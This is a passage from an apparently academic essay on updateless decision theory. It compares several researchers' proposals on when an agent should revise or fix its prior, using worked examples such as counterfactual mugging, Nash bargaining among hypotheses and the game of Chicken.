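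The argument justifies revising a prior for some reasons, but not in response to every fact. Macé, Clifton and Kollin had proposed something similar in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) for agents that fail to think of relevant possibilities. They were concerned about commitment races, in which rivals rush to commit first. An agent that commits early, while it is aware of only a few possibilities, may later think of one that would have changed its mind. Under their proposal, it then revises its prior to include that possibility and re-evaluates its plan using the revised prior.

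Suppose Ada has never imagined No-mega. After the coin lands tails, someone mentions the idea, and she decides she should have given it a prior probability of 0.4. Under the revised prior, the expected gain is 0.6 × 4,950 = $2,970 from paying and 0.4 × 10,000 = $4,000 from refusing, so she refuses. She hasn't used the fact that the coin landed tails, or even that she has met the original predictor. If she had settled on 0.1, she would have paid.

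LessWrong's short reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It is hard to tell which changes to allow. For example, Ada chooses her figure of 0.4 after seeing the coin, and if she wants to keep her $100, she has a motive to find No-mega plausible.

### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, offers a definite procedure. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them like parties to a negotiation. If they reached no agreement, the agent would follow the policy π₀ of an ordinary updating agent. It chooses the policy π that maximizes the product

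Π_i [EU_i(π) − EU_i(π₀)],

where EU_i is expected utility under hypothesis i. This is John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, and its purpose here is to ensure that no hypothesis does worse than it would if the agent updated.

Demski illustrates the need for it with a machine that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine can easily find out which they value. These are the expected utilities under its prior.

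| Policy | Values concern only the actual world | Values concern both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, a UDT machine finds out what people value and makes it. In the second, people who value puppies also care about how many puppies there would have been if people had valued rainbows, and vice versa. The machine therefore makes rainbows whatever it discovers, because they are easier to make. Under the bargaining procedure, it makes what people value, as the updating policy does. Any change from that policy would make the outcome better under one hypothesis and worse under the other.

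A reader thought that always making rainbows was the right answer if one took the assumptions at face value. Demski agreed, provided that the even split describes what people really care about. If it instead describes our uncertainty about our true values, he thinks the bargain is better by those values, whatever they turn out to be, but this is true only in comparison with the updating policy. Demski's procedure protects against the worst case, but if people do value rainbows, the bargain achieves only 100 by that standard, while a machine that always makes rainbows achieves 200.

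Counterfactual mugging shows the same drawback. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains Ada $10,000 under heads but loses her $100 under tails. She refuses, because a loss under any hypothesis rules a policy out. Suppose a second predictor asks for $100 on heads and rewards willing payers with $10,000 on tails. Paying both predictors leaves her $9,900 better off whichever way the coin lands, so neither hypothesis rules it out. Whether she pays in the original case depends on how she divides her prior. If the coin toss belongs within a single hypothesis, the expected utility of that hypothesis includes both results, and she pays.

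In 2024, Demski tried a simpler bargain. Ada starts with $500, and the predictor will visit five times using the same coin. She chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of her final wealth on heads and her final wealth on tails.

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
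| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | 0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops, which many people will find sensible. But this result assumes that failure to agree would leave both sides with nothing. If it left each with the $500 that an updating agent keeps, the tails side would refuse every payment. Maximizing the product is also the same as maximizing average log wealth, which is how selection ranks policies under shared risk. A fully updateless agent whose utility was the logarithm of its wealth would therefore also pay twice, without any bargaining or learning.

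Demski also admits that the procedure can't rank the policies two hypotheses would both accept if one values exactly what the other disvalues. Nothing can benefit both, so the product is zero for all of those policies. A broad prior, which is what created the problem, may contain many such pairs. He suggests that a policy might need support from only a large enough coalition of hypotheses.

The agreed policy, when there is one, maximizes expected utility under some set of weights on the hypotheses. Demski calls these weights the fair prior, as opposed to the honest prior, which expresses the agent's opinions. An agent that acts on the fair prior is still updateless in form, but it can't defend its choices by arguing that they have the best expected results in its own opinion, which was the original argument for paying.

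### When an act should depend on what one learns

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, doubts that any such proposal will be fully satisfactory. An agent has to decide, for each piece of information, whether to let its actions depend on that information. Doing so brings the benefits that the Ramsey-Good theorem describes, but it can also let others exploit the agent. Soto claims that no rule settles this choice independently of the agent's beliefs.

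His main example is the game of Chicken. Suppose Ada and Bruno drive towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 4, and the one who swerves gets 1. They get 2 each if both swerve and −10 each if they crash. Ada can see what Bruno does in time to react. If Bruno can't read her intentions, she thinks he will swerve with probability 0.9.

| Ada's policy | Bruno can read it | Bruno can't read it |
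|---|---|---|
| Go straight only if he swerves | 1 | 3.7 |
| Go straight whatever he does | 4 | 2.6 |

If Bruno knows that she will react to him, he goes straight and she has to swerve, but if he knows that she won't, he swerves. Committing to go straight is therefore the better policy for her if she thinks the probability that he can read her is above about 0.27. Bruno may reason the same way about her. If both commit before finding out what the other has done, they crash, even though each followed the best policy under a prior that didn't look unreasonable.

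Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents have to avoid information. In his view, learning means responding to new information as one's earlier self would have wanted. An updateless agent can look at anything, and it will make its actions depend on what it sees whenever that was the best policy. It should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent harms itself in order to punish it for knowing.

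Soto agreed, and called talk of being afraid of information a caricature. But he maintained that an agent still has to use its prior to decide, before the information arrives, which acts should depend on it, and that agents with different priors will decide differently and may collide. Yudkowsky's reply shows that information can't harm an updateless agent by the standard of its own prior. By that standard, the forecasts couldn't harm Bruno either, even though he interpreted them backwards. The reply doesn't show that the agent will do well if its prior is wrong, and Soto's drivers crash because each is wrong about the other.

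Soto thinks that "slow-learning policy selection" is a better model of real agents. A small agent, with little time to compute, recommends a policy that a larger agent then follows for a long time. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly than the larger one. For example, Ada might set her rules every New Year's Day based on her beliefs at the time and keep them for the year. She would pay the weekly predictor until the next January and then reconsider. Another contributor to the discussion added that a simple standpoint is easy for others to work out, which matters because a predictor can reward only what it can predict.

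Soto thinks no theory can solve the problems this approach leaves open, since nobody can both update and not update on the same thing. Demski is a little more hopeful, because an agent that receives many similar offers can accept some and refuse others, and so get part of each benefit.

### Earlier selves with other values

Choosing from an earlier standpoint usually means combining old beliefs with present values, which Richard Ngo finds suspicious. If Ada goes back so far that she no longer knows who or where she is, it isn't clear how she could know what she cares about. She could choose a policy that covers every set of values she might come to have, but then she has to weigh them against one another, and there is no standard way to do that. Ngo concludes that she would have to go back to her earlier values too, including her earlier views about how her values ought to change.

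He describes two worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and one where the reverse is true. Suppose a unit of resources makes ten of the easy item or one of the hard one, and a paperclip lover and a lollipop lover have one unit each. Before they know which world they are in, they would each gain from agreeing to make only the easy item. The paperclip lover could then expect 0.5 × 20 = 10 paperclips, compared with 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 without the deal. If lollipops turn out to be easy, the lollipop lover can say she would have kept such a deal and ask the paperclip lover for his unit. UDT tells him to hand it over, which leaves him with no paperclips.

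Ngo accepts this result. Soto thinks it leads to trouble, because an agent that also treats its own values as uncertain can end up sacrificing what it now cares about for worlds in which it would have cared about something easier to get. Another participant pointed out that early UDT researchers assumed fixed preferences, separate from knowledge, so they didn't face Ngo's question. Anyone who wants to apply the theory to people has to face it, because people's values change as they grow up.

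Ngo also suggests thinking of a mind as a group of parts that vote on what to do. A commitment is then a part that still votes but no longer learns. A strong fear of death works like this, and so does the fierce anger that makes some people hard to mistreat. Alice's revenge on Bob could come from such anger, without any calculation. Ngo describes trauma as evolution's approach to implementing UDT, and calls this phrasing provocative. A child whom society frightens into conforming may keep conforming as an adult who has better options. He stresses that this is only a small part of the story, and that such commitments work badly in many ways because the mind makes them before it has found better alternatives.

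Unlike a prior over all computable worlds, the fear and anger in Ngo's examples spread among our ancestors because they helped in dealings with real rivals. These responses can still misfire when circumstances change, and a person can't correct them simply by learning of the change.

### How far back to go

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a sequel to Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues for a recent standpoint. It uses a milder form of the mugging, in which a predictor offers you $10 on tails, and gives you $1,000 on heads if you would have turned down the $10. Before the toss, the expected value is $500 for turning down the $10 and $5 for taking it. An agent that hears of the offer before learning how the coin landed would therefore make itself updateless. This gives it a reason to stop updating from then on, but no strong reason to undo the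 updates it has already made. If it learns that the coin landed tails before it hears of the offer, taking the $10 seems best.

Defenders of UDT ask why anyone should build an agent that updates if it will want to stop as soon as it can. Wyeth answers that the designers already know a good deal about which universe they live in. A machine that is updateless from the start, with something like Solomonoff's prior, would give up some of what it could achieve in that universe to do better in universes its designers know are not theirs. Wyeth calls this a tax. However much evidence the machine sees, its choices still depend on its original prior, so it never comes to share its designers' beliefs in the way that matters for those choices. Wyeth would instead have the machine update at least until it knows what its designers know. Until then, they could prevent it from rewriting itself, or build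 it so that it doesn't want to.

Wyeth tentatively recommends that people adopt UDT from a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know when they decide. Wyeth adds that people can't bind themselves completely, and that problems of this kind hardly ever come up in everyday life.

The recommendation works only if one follows it just once. If Ada adopts Monday's beliefs as her standpoint, then on Friday she will pay if the coin landed tails on Wednesday, but not if she saw it land on Sunday. If she follows the recommendation again on Friday, she will adopt Friday's beliefs instead and refuse to pay. That change is an improvement according to Friday's beliefs but a mistake according to Monday's. She can't choose between the two standpoints by comparing expected utilities, because she would have to calculate them from one standpoint or the other.

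Ada can also compare standpoints by how their priors were formed. If selection and experience make a prior trustworthy, she has more reason to trust a later prior than an earlier one. What she inherited reflects her ancestors' successes, while her beliefs on the morning of the toss also reflect forty years of her own experience. Choosing from a standpoint before those years would discard much of what made her prior trustworthy.

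This also gives her a reason to treat the coin and the lizards differently. She has seen many coins, and about half of them landed heads. Demski similarly calls a toss fair if he can naturally see it as one of a series in which the share of heads approaches one half and there is no other pattern he could exploit. Nobody has a comparable record of Lizard World. An agent guided by such records would choose a standpoint late enough to include the evidence that supports its prior, but still earlier than the toss. Choosing from year-old beliefs does this roughly, as long as the agent learned about coins more than a year ago.

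But the record doesn't explain why Ada should stop just before the toss. The evidence that the coin landed tails is as good as the evidence that coins are usually fair, and an agent that trusts experience would normally use both. She needs a further reason to leave out the result, such as what people gain by being predictable. The record can include that gain when there are many independent coins, but not when a single coin has landed tails.

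Ada also can't always separate what she learned before a given date from what she learned after it. Ngo compares a mugging over a remote digit of pi with one over whether there are infinitely many primes. Ada could ignore the digit and reason as before. But her knowledge about the primes is connected to so much other mathematics that she couldn't ignore it without losing much of her ability to reason.

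Soto considers whether selection would favor agents that keep updating over agents that stake everything on a fixed prior. He compares the fixed-prior agents to bettors who maximize their expected wealth, who tend to be ruined sooner than bettors who maximize its growth rate. This comparison suggests that updating agents might last longer. But the fixed-prior agents might also exploit them in games like Chicken and take most of what they have, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.
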